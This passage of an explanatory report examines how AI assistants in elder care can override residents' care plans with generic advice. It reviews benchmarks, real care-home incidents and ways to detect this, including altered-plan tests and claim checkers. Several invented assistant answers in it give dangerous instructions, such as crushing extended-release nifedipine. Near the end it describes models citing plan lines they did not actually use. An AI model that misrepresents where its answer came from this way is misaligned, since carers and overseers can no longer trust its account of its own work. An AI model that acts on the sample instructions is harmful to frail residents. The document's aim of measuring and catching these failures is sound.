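A grader can also substitute its own knowledge. In *Task Matters*, a passage recommended sandpaper and motor oil for toothache, and a model repeated this, as the task required. The grader, GPT-4o, marked the answer wrong because the advice was harmful. In a test on care plans, a similar grader might accept the glass of water because offering water is good advice for nearly everyone.

### Recognising a guideline and applying it

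Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, tested whether models familiar with clinical guidelines follow them without being given the text. A language model turned each of 32,155 recommendations, drawn from 3,418 guidelines, into a conversation. In one task, the tested model read a conversation that applied the recommendation and had to identify the recommendation and name the guideline. In another, it had to continue the conversation, and a second model judged whether its reply followed the recommendation.

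The eight models identified between 71.1% and 89.6% of the recommendations but followed only 21.8% to 63.2%. GPT-5 and the much smaller Llama3-8B identified nearly the same share (79.5% and 79.4%), but GPT-5 followed 63.2% and Llama3-8B only 21.8%. How many recommendations a model identifies is therefore a poor guide to how many it will follow.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because recognising written advice is easier than producing it unprompted, and all eight models date from August 2025 or earlier. But the gap is wide in every model, and the 56 clinicians who reviewed the benchmark judged nearly all of the conversations suitable.

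The models had no guideline text to replace, so these failures are not substitution either, but they are relevant when a care plan is missing. A model that can discuss swallowing guidelines may still fail to use them when a carer asks about a tablet. Models also often fail to name the guideline a carer should consult. Even GPT-5 named the right one only 29.7% of the time.

### Why the results differ so much

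How often models depart from a document depends partly on the task they are given. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, models told to answer only from a document followed a false sentence in it nearly every time. When told to use their own knowledge, they followed the same sentence between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. Carers' questions, such as "How do I give this tablet?", usually contain neither instruction, so the source of the answer depends on the model unless the surrounding software specifies one.

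Measured rates of departure also depend on how answers are graded. Nine primary care physicians took Google's test on 200 cases, and only 50.5% of their plans counted as adherent, mostly because they had left things out. Doctors write short notes, and the grading rewards complete lists. A model can therefore lose marks in that test without contradicting the guideline. The wound-care study by Bali and colleagues also counted several kinds of error unrelated to substituting general knowledge for instructions.

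Whether models accept text that contradicts what they have learned depends partly on how plausible the text is. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* compares two earlier studies that appear to contradict each other. Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced names in existing passages, and models kept their own answers about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) supplied fluent passages written to support the false answer, and models accepted about 96% of them. Replacing a name leaves clues to the original throughout the passage, whereas a newly written passage is consistent throughout.

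Whether a model follows a text may depend more on the text's consistency than on whether its claim is believable. That would help explain why models followed altered trial reports in MedCounterFact that recommended a hammer for earache. If so, a model would more easily override a half-updated care plan, with thickened drinks on one page and a cup of tea at bedtime on another, than a consistent one.

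In *Task Matters*, repeating a contradicting passage also improved the answers that were supposed to come from it, about as much as adding an explanation of the contradiction did.

Longer texts make it harder for a model to find the instruction that applies. Every Gemini model did better with the excerpt than with the full guideline. The difference was largest for the weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which scored 86.1% with the excerpt and 77.5% with the full text, a gap of 8.6 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a gap of 3.8 points. Document length may also explain why three of the small models in *HealthContradict* did worse with a correct document than with none. Mrs Hale's plan is short, but a care home might give its assistant her whole record, including years of daily notes.

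Newer models usually do better. With the full guideline, adherence rose from 77.5% for the oldest small Gemini model to 92.4% for the newest standard one. This improvement may not apply to every kind of conflict. In *Task Matters*, the performance of GPT-5.2, the most advanced model in the study, fell the most when it had to answer from absurd passages.

A model that has learned more also has more answers that a document could contradict. Suppose an older model, when answering without the care plans, contradicts them on 50 questions. Given the plans, it still gives its own answer instead of the plan's on 12% of those questions. A newer model has firm answers to more questions, so it contradicts the plans on 100, but it keeps its own answer on only 6% of those once it has the plans. Both models replace the plan's answer six times, so residents would be no safer with the newer one, even though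 it follows the plans more often when they conflict with its own answers.

### A document about one patient

All of these tests used general facts or general guidelines. Jang, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *DischargeBench*, came closer to a care plan by using the discharge notes of 320 real hospital patients. Eight models, including GPT-5.5, explained the notes in conversation to patients simulated by another model. A grading model then broke the explanations into single claims and judged each claim in two ways:

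- whether the note supported it, contradicted it or did neither;
- whether it was appropriate, questionable or harmful as medical advice, regardless of the note.

Judging claims separately in these two ways helps find substitutions, because a check of medical accuracy alone would accept the claim about the glass of water.

Contradictions were rare. About 2 in 10,000 claims from GPT-5.5 gave wrong instructions. The rate was highest for MedGemma-4b, a small medical model, at about 1 in 50. The grader tended to label claims harmful when physicians did not, so Jang and colleagues think the true rates may be lower, though they based this on only 80 physician-labelled claims.

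Omissions were much more common. Even GPT-5.5 covered only about 70% of the topics on the checklist, partly because the checklist included procedures even when the patient had not had one.

The low rate of contradiction has the same weakness as the 3% in the care home example, because it is calculated over all claims, including the many on which the note and ordinary advice agree. Suppose they differed on one claim in 100. Two wrong instructions in 10,000 claims would then mean two in 100 conflicts, or 2%, if both errors replaced the note's instruction with ordinary advice. That would still be a good result, but nobody has counted the conflicts in these notes. Jang and colleagues also excluded patients with cognitive conditions, so the results do not cover people with dementia, who may need unusual instructions about food, drink and medicines and may be unable to notice when an assistant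 gets them wrong.

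## How substitution can harm older people in care

GPT-5.5 rarely gave wrong instructions when it explained discharge notes. A wrong instruction injures someone only if a carer believes it and acts on it, and the person is frail enough for the action to do damage. Many wrong answers probably hurt nobody because at least one of these conditions isn't met.

### From an answer to an injury

The path has four links:

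1. The assistant gives a plausible answer that contradicts the plan.
2. The carer cannot check the answer, or doesn't.
3. She acts on it, and the action damages a frail body.
4. Nobody notices in time to prevent the damage or stop it getting worse.

Harm can be prevented at four points. First, the assistant may follow the care plan, or give an answer odd enough to make the carer suspicious. Second, the carer may have the plan open or be working beside someone who knows the resident. Third, the carer may notice the mistake from a pharmacist's label, or because the resident objects that she never takes her tablets that way. Fourth, someone may recognise the mistake afterwards and call for help at once.

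Three deaths in Australia show how these protections can fail, although the published account does not mention AI. The Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission, the national regulator, issued an alert after a coroner investigated the deaths of three aged care residents between August 2024 and September 2025. Staff gave each resident medicine intended for someone else. They did not follow the standard checks, were unfamiliar with the service and were distracted. They also did not recognise drugs that act on the mind as high-risk, and they did not escalate the mistake urgently after detecting it.

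According to the alert, the third link is stronger in old age because frail older people are highly sensitive to the side effects of medicines, and the risk grows with the number they take. In *Care homes' use of medicines study* (Barber, Alldred and colleagues, 2009), 256 residents of 55 British homes were taking an average of eight medicines each.

The expected number of injuries can be written as a product:

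injuries = conflicts × share substituted × share acted on × share that injure someone

Suppose carers in a group of homes ask an AI assistant 500 questions a year on which the residents' plans and general advice differ. If the assistant replaces the plan's instruction with general advice in 12% of its answers, it gives 60 wrong instructions. If carers act on half of these, and one in ten of those actions injures someone before anyone can intervene, there are 3 injuries a year. Halving any of these three shares would halve the injuries, so a home that cannot improve the assistant can still protect residents by making their plans easier to check, so that carers act on fewer wrong instructions.

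This calculation is too optimistic if the same conditions raise the risk at several steps at once. Suppose experienced day staff receive half of the 60 wrong answers, act on 20% of them and injure someone in 5% of those cases. New night staff receive the other half, act on 80% and injure someone in 15% of those cases. The average rates are still 50% and 10%, but the total rises to 3.9 injuries, of which 3.6 happen at night. An average across all staff would hide most of the danger to residents whose carers are new and working alone.

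### Three residents

Like Mrs Hale, the three residents below are invented. In each case the assistant has the plan and gives the usual advice instead.

| Resident | The carer's question | The plan | The assistant's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr Reed, who struggles with tablets | "Can I crush his nifedipine?" | "Nifedipine ER: swallow whole. Do not crush." | "Yes, crush it and mix it with yoghurt." |
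| Mrs Patel, who has heart failure | "It's hot and she's thirsty. What should I do?" | "No more than 1.5 litres of fluid a day. Count all drinks." | "Offer her a drink every hour and encourage her to finish it." |
| Mr Cole, whose legs are weak after a stroke | "How do I get him out of his chair?" | "Two carers and the hoist for every transfer." | "Stand beside him and help him push up on a count of three." |

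#### A tablet that must stay whole

People who cannot swallow tablets easily are often advised to crush them. According to *Administration of aspirin tablets using a novel gel-based swallowing aid*, guidance frequently recommends altering a tablet to reduce the risk of choking. *Perceived Usability of Tablet Crushers* cites surveys in which 18–80% of people in aged-care facilities and hospitals had their tablets or capsules modified, a range that depends partly on the survey method.

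Mr Reed's tablet is an exception because it is extended release ("ER"), which means it releases the drug slowly over a day. The drug, nifedipine, lowers blood pressure. A 60 mg tablet would release 2.5 mg an hour on average. If a carer crushes the tablet, Mr Reed gets the whole day's dose at once.

The Patient Safety Authority (2026), a Pennsylvania state agency, describes a patient who was given crushed extended-release nifedipine, became lethargic with low blood pressure, and needed resuscitation and a breathing tube. *Fatality from administration of labetalol and crushed extended-release nifedipine* reports the death of a 38-year-old woman in hospital. Staff crushed her nifedipine and two other blood pressure drugs and gave them through a tube into her stomach. Her heart slowed and then stopped. She was much younger than most care home residents, but she was already seriously ill, and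 one of the other drugs, labetalol, also slows the heart. The report therefore describes the crushed tablet as a contributing factor in her death.

The harm may not be obvious straight away. Worst Pills, Best Pills, an American consumer guide to medicines, describes a hospital patient whose long-acting oxycodone, a strong opioid painkiller, was crushed because she had trouble swallowing it. The next day her breathing weakened and she fell into a coma. A care home worker could easily mistake the first hours of such an overdose for an afternoon nap.

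Mr Reed's chart or his pharmacist could prevent the harm. *Don't rush to crush*, a notice from Western Australia's health department, states that staff must never crush slow-release medicines and should ask the pharmacist about alternatives. It lists eight abbreviations for these products, including SR, MR, XL and ER, which a new carer may not recognise. In *Medication administration errors for older people in long-term residential care*, Szczepura, Wild and Nelson (2011) studied a barcode system in 13 homes that could detect attempts to give a medicine at the wrong time or to the wrong person. Scanning a barcode identifies the tablet, but it cannot stop a carer from crushing it afterwards.

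General medical knowledge could also protect Mr Reed. The rule against crushing applies to the product itself, so a model has probably learned it from drug information. An assistant that recalled the rule would give the right answer even without his chart. The mistake is more likely if the carer types "his blood pressure tablet", or leaves out the letters "ER", and the model relies on its advice about swallowing instead.

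#### A limit on drinks

Older people can become dehydrated easily, so encouraging them to drink in hot weather is normally good advice. In heart failure, however, the heart pumps too weakly and the body may hold on to water, which collects in the legs and lungs. A doctor may therefore limit how much the person drinks. Mrs Patel's limit is recorded only in her care plan, as is the thickness of Mrs Hale's drinks, so a drug label would not show it.

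One extra cup of tea is unlikely to harm her, but repeating the advice every hour for several days could. If she drinks half a litre over her limit each day, the extra fluid could add up to two kilograms to her weight in four days, though she would pass some of it. Her ankles might swell, and she might become breathless when lying down.

Because the harm develops slowly, staff have more chances to catch the mistake. Someone who weighs Mrs Patel each morning could notice that she has gained weight before she becomes short of breath, and a record of her drinks would show the mistake sooner. But several carers may each offer her a reasonable amount to drink without knowing what the others gave her. An assistant that repeats the same advice on every shift would make that more likely.

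This case shows how harm could happen but, unlike the other two, is not based on a recorded injury. Following the limit may also be unsafe. If Mrs Patel has been vomiting or is sweating heavily in the heat, somebody needs to ask her doctor or nurse whether 1.5 litres is still right. The assistant's answer is harmful because the carer never learns that there is a limit, and so has no reason to ask.

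#### Two carers and a hoist

In Mr Cole's case, the carer has almost no time to correct the mistake. "Stand beside him and count to three" suits someone who needs a little steadying, but Mr Cole needs a hoist. If his legs give way, one carer cannot hold his weight, and both may fall. The second link is the last good opportunity to prevent the injury, because the carer has to find out about the hoist before she starts to lift.

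Transfers can be fatal even with two carers. Local Government Lawyer's *Healthcare firm and director to pay £335,000+ after care home resident death* reports on a prosecution over the death of a 100-year-old woman, who fell from a hoist in a Bedfordshire care home in August 2010 and died the next day. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces workplace safety law in Britain, concluded that a better system for moving residents, with proper training, could have prevented her death. According to the law firm Irwin Mitchell, the local council had not recommended that hoist as suitable for her condition, and neither carer had adequate training in using it.

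In 2018 another resident, who had dementia and had lost a leg, fell as two staff members were about to move her from a bath hoist to a wheelchair. She broke her jaw, and the Care Quality Commission (CQC) prosecuted the home.

These cases show that "use a hoist" would be an incomplete answer, because the carer also needs to know which hoist to use and how to use it with the particular person. An assistant could give the right number of carers and still replace the rest of the plan with general instructions for different equipment. The cases do not measure the added risk of moving Mr Cole alone, because neither woman was injured by a lone carer who ignored a plan for two.

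### What studies of advice to carers have tested

Three recent studies examined how well language models advise carers. *AI in Home Care* (Pérez-Esteve, Guilabert and colleagues, 2025) compared the models' instructions with professional training scripts. *Empowering Informal Caregivers of Persons With Early-Stage Dementia by Large Language Models* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether extra dementia-care knowledge improved the answers. *One Question, Four Voices* (Ni, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared replies from carers, physicians and models. None of the studies gave a model an individual care plan.

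| Study | What the model received | What the researchers assessed |
|---|---|---|
| Pérez-Esteve and colleagues | A request for general instructions | Quality and errors, against professional scripts for 10 tasks |
| Zhou and colleagues | A question, with or without prompts built from 90 general questions and answers about dementia care | Experts' ratings of accuracy, usefulness, safety and other qualities |
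| Ni and colleagues | A question, with or without related posts from carers' forums | Style, emotional support, information and topics |

#### Confidence without all the steps

Pérez-Esteve and colleagues chose 10 home care tasks, including giving insulin, managing heart failure and moving a person safely. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Copilot in 2024 and collected 60 responses in all. Two reviewers assessed the responses to each task, using five-point scales and detailed instructions that health professionals had prepared.

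GPT-4o did best overall. Its answers scored 4.6 out of 5 for the confidence they would give a carer, but only 3.0 for how well their content matched the professional instructions. It left out relevant information in six of the 10 tasks and gave incorrect information in one. Copilot also left out relevant information in six tasks and gave incorrect information in two, while GPT-3.5 left out relevant information in eight but gave no incorrect information. With so few tasks, the differences in error types between the models could easily be due to chance.

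The models scored lowest on adapting to different circumstances: 2.5 for GPT-4o, 2.0 for Copilot and 1.4 for GPT-3.5. This weakness is worrying for someone like Mr Cole, whose needs differ from the standard case. But the models had no individual care plan to work from, so the scores cannot show whether they would have replaced one. Pérez-Esteve and colleagues also did not grade errors by severity, though they point out that a missing step in giving insulin could threaten someone's life, while one in routine hygiene might cause only mild discomfort.

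The study compared the models with ideal professional instructions, which may make them look worse than a comparison with the hurried advice people often get. It also did not observe any carers using the answers, so it did not test its conclusion that such tools could reduce carers' errors. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless later cite the study as having demonstrated a reduction.

#### Supplied knowledge about dementia

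Zhou and colleagues came closer to testing supplied instructions. A nurse practitioner answered 90 common questions about dementia care using material from organisations such as the Alzheimer's Association, and a researcher with nursing expertise reviewed the answers. The team used these to build prompts for one version of ChatGPT-4o and left the other unchanged. Both versions then answered 32 new questions.

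Twelve experts, including two informal caregivers, rated the answers without knowing which version produced them. Six experts each rated 18 pairs of answers and the other six each rated 14, so each quality received 192 pairs of ratings. The version with extra knowledge gave significantly more practical and relevant advice. The two versions did not differ significantly in accuracy, safety or potential harm.

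The satisfaction results contradict each other. The abstract and the main results report that experts were more satisfied with the enhanced version, but the average scores were 4.58 out of 7 for that version and 5.44 for the ordinary one. The paper treats the ordinary version's higher score as a strength without reconciling it with the reported finding.

Typical questions in the study were about the early signs of dementia or local support in Spanish. The supplied answers were meant to help caregivers in general, and the study did not test what happened when those answers conflicted with the model's own knowledge. An assistant could therefore score well and still give advice that goes against a person's care plan, such as telling Mrs Patel's daughter to keep refilling her glass.

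#### A reply that resembles a doctor's

The third study helps explain why a carer may accept a wrong answer. Ni and colleagues collected 85 questions that dementia carers had posted on ALZConnected, an online forum, in 2023. They compared the replies of other forum members with answers from four physicians, GPT-4 and CareGPT. CareGPT is a version of GPT-4 that searched more than 50,000 forum posts and used the four closest matches and the comments on them.

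Software scored the replies on 28 measures. On a scale from 0 to 1, both AI systems scored above 0.92 for information and practical advice, close to the physicians' 0.93, while other carers scored about 0.69. The AI replies contained far more language that the software classified as caring, scoring above 0.8, compared with 0.45 for physicians and 0.33 for other carers. GPT-4's answers were about 180 words longer than the physicians'.

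These figures measure how well the advice was written and don't show whether it was right. A language model gave some of the scores, although its scores closely matched human ratings on a sample of 15 questions. If a polite, detailed and well-organised reply left out a resident's fluid limit, a carer would see little in the writing to warn her of the omission.

The posts CareGPT retrieved made little difference to this tone. Two people checked the posts for the same 15 questions and judged that about 82% had visibly influenced the reply, yet CareGPT's scores were close to those of ordinary GPT-4. An answer's tone is therefore a poor guide to where its content came from. The posts also came from other families, and no clinician had approved them for the person receiving care. Ni and colleagues did not assess whether any of the advice was safe to follow.

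Other carers often answered by describing what had happened in their own homes, which the models could not do. They raised practical problems such as legal authority over a relative's money. Their experience may be a better guide to daily life with dementia than a tidy list of suggestions, but it concerns a different person, so one family's solution could be wrong for another.

### What already goes wrong without an assistant

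An assistant should be compared with the care people receive now, in which staff often don't follow good instructions. Sometimes the plan is correct but staff don't read it. HSE's *Fine for care home company after failures resulted in resident's death* describes how 96-year-old Peggy Campbell died after a meal in June 2022. Her plan required close supervision while she ate, but the two agency carers on her unit were responsible for 12 residents. One served her meal, left to fetch a drink and then had to deal with two urgent problems elsewhere, leaving her alone for up to 20 minutes. The law firm Birketts reports that HSE also found the home had failed to make sure staff knew residents' care plans, and reports a £1.8 million fine for the company.

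An agency carer could have learned about the supervision from an assistant that quoted her care plan, but there would still have been no third carer to sit with her.

Care staff also commonly crush tablets that should be left whole. *Adult Patients with Difficulty Swallowing Oral Dosage Forms*, a review of earlier research, includes an observational study of 160 people in two Australian aged care facilities. Staff crushed 75 medicines for 29 of these people, including 24 medicines (32%) that should not have been crushed under national guidelines. In a larger study in the same review, 197 of 1,943 residents received at least one medicine that staff had altered inappropriately. The first study used a small convenience sample, so the 32% may not hold elsewhere, but these errors were common enough that good general advice could help considerably.

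An assistant would reduce such errors only if it prevented more than it caused. If it had led staff to leave 12 of those 24 tablets whole, but also to crush five others that they would have given correctly, there would have been seven fewer errors.

General advice is most useful where the right action is much the same for everyone, or where the carer has no care plan. Pérez-Esteve and colleagues judged the models' guidance on choking and on giving insulin sufficient for carers to do these tasks safely. When someone is choking, the carer has no time to look up their care plan. A carer can learn how to use an insulin pen from general advice, but the dose has to come from the person's own prescription.

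At home, the choice may be between general advice and no advice. Parand, Garfield and colleagues (2016) note in *Carers' Medication Administration Errors in the Domiciliary Setting* that people take most medicines in their own homes, increasingly with a carer's help, while research on medicine safety has concentrated on hospitals. If a daughter caring for a parent has never received written instructions, an assistant has none to replace. A sound general answer could help her, as long as it also makes clear which details she needs to get from the pharmacist.

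#### The investigations in English care homes

England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) is examining what goes wrong with medicines in care homes. Its *Medication safety in care homes for older people* (2026) announced three local investigations on 14 October 2026, to be followed by a wider review, which HSSIB expects to publish in autumn 2027. HSSIB's *News, events and blog* had listed no report from these investigations by 13 November.

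The announcement describes problems that HSSIB identified while preparing the work. Homes differ in their access to professional support, medication reviews, staff training and digital systems. When several organisations share responsibility, a resident may miss an important medicine, or staff may not understand or act on a change. In an earlier investigation, announced in *Report emphasises importance of clear information to support safe and timely medication* (2025), HSSIB had stressed the need to share patient information when people leave hospital.

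The new investigations cover three situations, and an assistant could make a different mistake in each. HSSIB's announcement does not discuss AI, so the examples here are only possibilities:

- **A resident moves between care settings.** The home may still have the old medicines list, and an assistant that follows it would repeat an instruction the hospital has changed.
- **A resident needs a medicine at a particular time.** General advice to take tablets with breakfast could delay a dose that the plan sets for 7 a.m.
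- **A resident has an "as required" medicine.** The assistant may answer without asking how the person is now or when the last dose was.

Only the second example is substitution. The problems HSSIB has described so far mostly involve missing information, unclear responsibilities and uneven support, which would remain even if every assistant followed its instructions perfectly.

### Evidence from real incidents

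None of the injuries, prosecutions and studies described above is a documented case of an assistant overriding a care plan, so the evidence for harm from substitution is indirect. Tests show that models sometimes depart from supplied text, and incident reports show that the kinds of actions that could result can injure people.

General warnings about chatbots are not evidence of substitution. TechTarget's *More patients use AI chatbots. Is this a patient safety risk?* (2026) reports that ECRI, an American patient safety organisation, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots as the year's biggest health technology hazard. ECRI was concerned about false, misleading or biased information and about tools that nobody had validated for health care. These concerns justify caution, but an invented fact or a poor answer to a general question does not show that a model had a care plan and replaced it.

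One published example involves the opposite fault, a tool that relied too much on the text it was supplied. *Ethical Imperatives for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Clinical Nursing* (Tu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a nurse whose AI tool retrieved a 2014 guideline on preventing pressure injuries, which recommended turning patients every two hours. The nurse followed this rule and missed the early signs of a deep tissue injury, which newer guidance would have told her to monitor more closely. The paper calls this a case but gives no source, date or place, so it is better read as an illustration.

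The lack of a documented incident is weak evidence that substitution is harmless, because records from care homes are poor. Yorkshire & Humber AHSN's *Medicines Safety in Care Homes Report March 2020* (2020) describes a review of national datasets that found no data directly attributable to giving medicines in care homes. At that time, homes could not report to the main national system for patient safety incidents. *Review of residential and nursing care home policies on safety incident reporting* (2025) still described reporting in care homes as poorly understood.

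Staff may also have reasons not to report errors. *Medication administration in aged care facilities*, a review that included 47 studies of medication errors, found that homes documented incidents inconsistently and that workers feared punishment. A carer who made an error after relying on a chatbot without permission would have another reason not to report it.

Even an honest report could leave out the assistant's part in the injury. If a carer crushed Mr Reed's tablet, the form would probably record the drug, the time and what she did. The home could not tell substitution from an ordinary mistake unless someone had also kept her question, the text the assistant received and its answer.

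## How substitution can be detected

A carer who reads "Change the dressing every three days" cannot tell whether the model took the interval from the care plan or repeated the one that suits most people. Before anyone relies on the assistant, staff can investigate by asking the same question many times and changing the text they supply. Once the assistant is in use, a carer is waiting for a single answer, so a checking program has to judge that answer without such tests.

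### Changing one detail of the plan

Mr Grant, another invented resident, has a leg wound. His plan says to change the dressing every three days, and we can suppose that the model would also say three days without the plan. Staff could run an altered-document test as follows:

1. In a new conversation, ask how often to change Mr Grant's dressing without supplying his plan. The reply is the no-document answer.
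2. In a second conversation, supply the plan and ask again.
3. Make a copy of the plan that says five days and is otherwise identical. Supply it in a third conversation and ask again.
4. See whether the answer changes from three days to five.

| No plan | Plan says 3 days | Copy says 5 days | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 3 days | 5 days | The model takes the interval from the text |
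| 3 days | 3 days | 3 days | The model gives its own answer whatever the text says |
| 3 days | 3 days | "The plan says 5 days, which is longer than usual. Check with the nurse." | The model read the instruction and questioned it |
| 3 days | 3 days | 7 days | The model misread the text or invented an interval |

Without the altered copy of the care plan, a test could not distinguish a model that uses the plan from one that ignores it. Both would give the correct interval of three days and get full marks for adherence. The fault would be noticed only when a nurse changed Mr Grant's interval to five days and the assistant continued to output three.

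Staff need to change the interval everywhere it appears in the copy of the care plan, because a model may be more likely to override a plan that contradicts itself. The new value should also be plausible and safe, since a model might reasonably reject a dangerous one. If the answer doesn't change, staff should check that the model received the altered line. They also have to keep the altered copy out of the real records.

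A short test can easily miss substitution. If an assistant replaces the care instructions with its own answer in 2% of cases where the two conflict, a test of 50 such cases has about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of finding no substitutions. With 150 cases, the chance falls to about 5%. Staff would also have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model.

Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *When Knowledge Changes*, automated this kind of test for RAG systems. Their program doesn't need to know the right answer. It compares the answer from the original documents (y) with the answer from the changed ones (y′):

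change that leaves the relevant fact alone → y′ should mean the same as y

change that alters the relevant fact → y′ should match the new fact

Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. Kim and colleagues made 11 kinds of change, from typing errors to contradictory passages, and ran 28,500 altered versions of 1,500 questions about company finances and imaginary people and places. They made most of the changes in two ways. Changing the stored documents tests the search and the model together. Changing the passages after the search has found them ensures that the model receives the change, so any failure comes from the model. A care home could use both methods to tell substitution from failed retrieval.

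On average, the answers broke the expected relation in 4.9–10.2% of runs, depending on the question set and where the change was made. The range was 11.5–27.6% when the change was an added passage that contradicted the original fact. These are not substitution rates, because the original fact was often still in the text and a model could have kept its first answer by relying on it. Kim and colleagues also used only questions that the model got wrong without the documents, so it rarely had a sound answer of its own to use instead. A care home should choose questions on which the model already has a firm answer.

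Kim and colleagues report that their test identified faults with F1 scores between 0.927 and 1.000. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of faults caught with the share of alarms that are right. The best measure from RAGAS, a toolkit that scores one answer at a time, reached 0.570. Part of this lead comes from the study's design, because the first answer to every question was right. After a harmless change, checking whether the second answer matched the first was therefore almost the same as checking whether it was correct.

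A related test changes the patient's details instead of the document. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) compared 28 models on questions that follow medication guidelines and on versions with changed patient information. Mean accuracy fell from 63.6% to 45.1% on the changed versions, and every model did worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model on those versions, solved only 48.3% of the linked pairs. A good score on a fixed set of questions is therefore weak evidence that a model bases its answers on the relevant patient details.

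### What nursing evaluations measure

Published evaluations of nursing assistants give a care provider little help with this. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Applications, Technical Characteristics, and Evaluation Approaches of Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Nursing*, reviewed 28 studies from 2024 to 2026:

| What the studies evaluated | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| The generated answer or other output | 27 |
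| Implementation or outcomes, such as user satisfaction | 10 |
| Safety and reliability | 9 |
| The search for relevant passages | 4 |

Researchers cannot tell substitution from failed retrieval unless they examine the search. Only four of the 28 studies took place in real clinical settings. The rest mostly used old records, prepared questions or simulated cases.

None of the measures in the review's table tests what a model does when the supplied text conflicts with its own knowledge. The closest are faithfulness, which one study used for an assistant that gives instructions after surgery, and context adherence, which another used for a chatbot that teaches nurses about chronic wounds. Faithfulness is usually the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved text supports. A model that ignored Mr Grant's original plan would still get a perfect faithfulness score, because the plan agreed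 with the model's own knowledge. Some of the studies may have included questions where the text and the model's knowledge conflict without reporting a separate measure for them. The review also excluded preprints, so it could have missed recent tests.

Several studies also scored answers by how many words they shared with a reference answer. A wrong interval lowers this score only slightly. For example, "Change the dressing every three days" shares five of its six words with "Change the dressing every five days".

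One reviewed study developed an assistant to advise on helping people with dementia use the toilet, and rated its answers for inappropriateness and danger. Such a rating would catch obviously bad advice, but probably not advice that is sensible for most people and wrong for one resident.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

Once the assistant is in use, a program can compare each claim in an answer with the plan, as Jang and colleagues' grader did with discharge notes. Suppose Mr Grant's plan now reads:

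> Left leg: change the dressing every 5 days. Clean with saline. Put nothing on the surrounding skin except the prescribed ointment. If there is a new smell, phone the nurse.

The assistant replies: "Wash your hands and clean the wound with saline. Rub a little moisturiser into the skin around it. Change the dressing every three days." A checker might return these verdicts:

| Claim | Verdict | What happened |
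|---|---|---|
| Clean the wound with saline | Supported | The answer follows the plan |
| Change the dressing every three days | Contradicted | Probably substitution |
| Wash your hands | Absent | Harmless supplementation |
| Rub in moisturiser | Absent | The plan's rule about the skin forbids it |

Mr Grant's plan forbids moisturiser without naming it, just as Mrs Hale's plan ruled out ice cream. A checker that looks for matching statements may therefore label the moisturiser "absent", the same as hand washing. If the checker sees only part of a long record, it can also label a claim "absent" when a line it hasn't seen plainly contradicts that claim. Raising an alarm for every absent claim would interrupt the carer over hand washing, but raising none would let the moisturiser through.

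A "contradicted" verdict doesn't prove substitution either, but the program could get stronger evidence by asking for the no-document answer.

The answer also omits the instruction to phone the nurse about a new smell. The checker does not assess this omission because the answer makes no claim about it, so every claim could be supported while the carer still misses a warning. Only a separate check of the plan's steps against the answer would find the omission.

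A second model that edits answers can create omissions too. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering on a Heart Failure Dataset*, Zhang, Phan and colleagues (2026) used one to refine answers to questions that patients and carers might ask. The answers' overlap with the reference text rose by 24%, but the share of the reference answers' words that they included fell by 13%. The refined answers were more concise, but they may have lost some useful information.

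For Mr Grant, the checker has to compare the answer with his own plan, since a general guideline might well support three days. *CuraView* (2026) does this with hospital discharge summaries, looking for statements that contradict the patient's electronic record.

### How often claim checkers are wrong

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, tested an automated checker and then reviewed the claims it flagged by hand. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease from its own knowledge, without seeing the guidelines. GPT-4.1-mini, a cheaper model, split the answers into claims. For each claim about the guidelines, it read five retrieved passages and classified the claim as supported, refuted or unverifiable. The researchers tried four ways of searching the guidelines and ran each three times.

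The checker marked 606 claims as refuted. The audit sorted them as follows:

| Audit finding | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicted the guideline | 284 | 47% |
| The claim agreed with the guideline and the checker was wrong | 235 | 39% |
| Another source supported the claim, and the guideline did not directly contradict it | 50 | 8% |
| The claim followed a different edition of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

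Fewer than half of the alarms pointed to real errors by the study's definition. A care home would probably also want to know about claims from a different edition, because an assistant that gives last year's advice when this year's plan differs is substituting. Counting those alarms as useful would raise the useful share to 53%.

The checker also missed many errors. A single run found only 36–41% of the 59 distinct errors the audit identified, and three runs combined found 71–80%. These figures may be too high, because the 59 include only errors that the checker flagged at least once.

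A doctor reviewed 100 claims that the checker had accepted, without seeing its verdicts, and found five wrong. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, Masimov and colleagues estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, or about 450 of 14,274. The uncertainty is wide, from 95 to 963, but on the central estimate the checker missed more wrong claims than the 284 it caught. All five errors were near misses, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats a minute instead of 170. Writing three days instead of five is a similar mistake.

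GPT-5.4, a stronger checker, reviewed the same evidence and confirmed 82% of the real errors, but it also upheld 48% of the mistaken alarms. Of the 11 accepted claims it disputed, three were wrong, compared with two of 89 chosen at random from the accepted claims it did not dispute. A care home with little time for review could start with the claims on which two checkers disagree.

Letting software rewrite the flagged claims is riskier, because it can flag a correct instruction by mistake and replace it with a wrong one before the carer sees it. Rewriting introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors left in the final answers.

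A checker might do better on a care plan, which is often short enough to read in full. But Masimov and colleagues could not measure how well their checker detects substitution, because GPT-5.4 was not given a guideline to replace. Its errors may have differed from those of a model that has read a care plan and departed from it.

### Citations and the model's own account

An assistant can cite a line of the care plan beside each claim. This helps a carer check the claims against the plan, but it doesn't prove that the model used those lines. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) describes how a model can produce an answer without using the passages it was given, then find one that fits and cite it. The citation is correct even though the answer did not come from the cited text.

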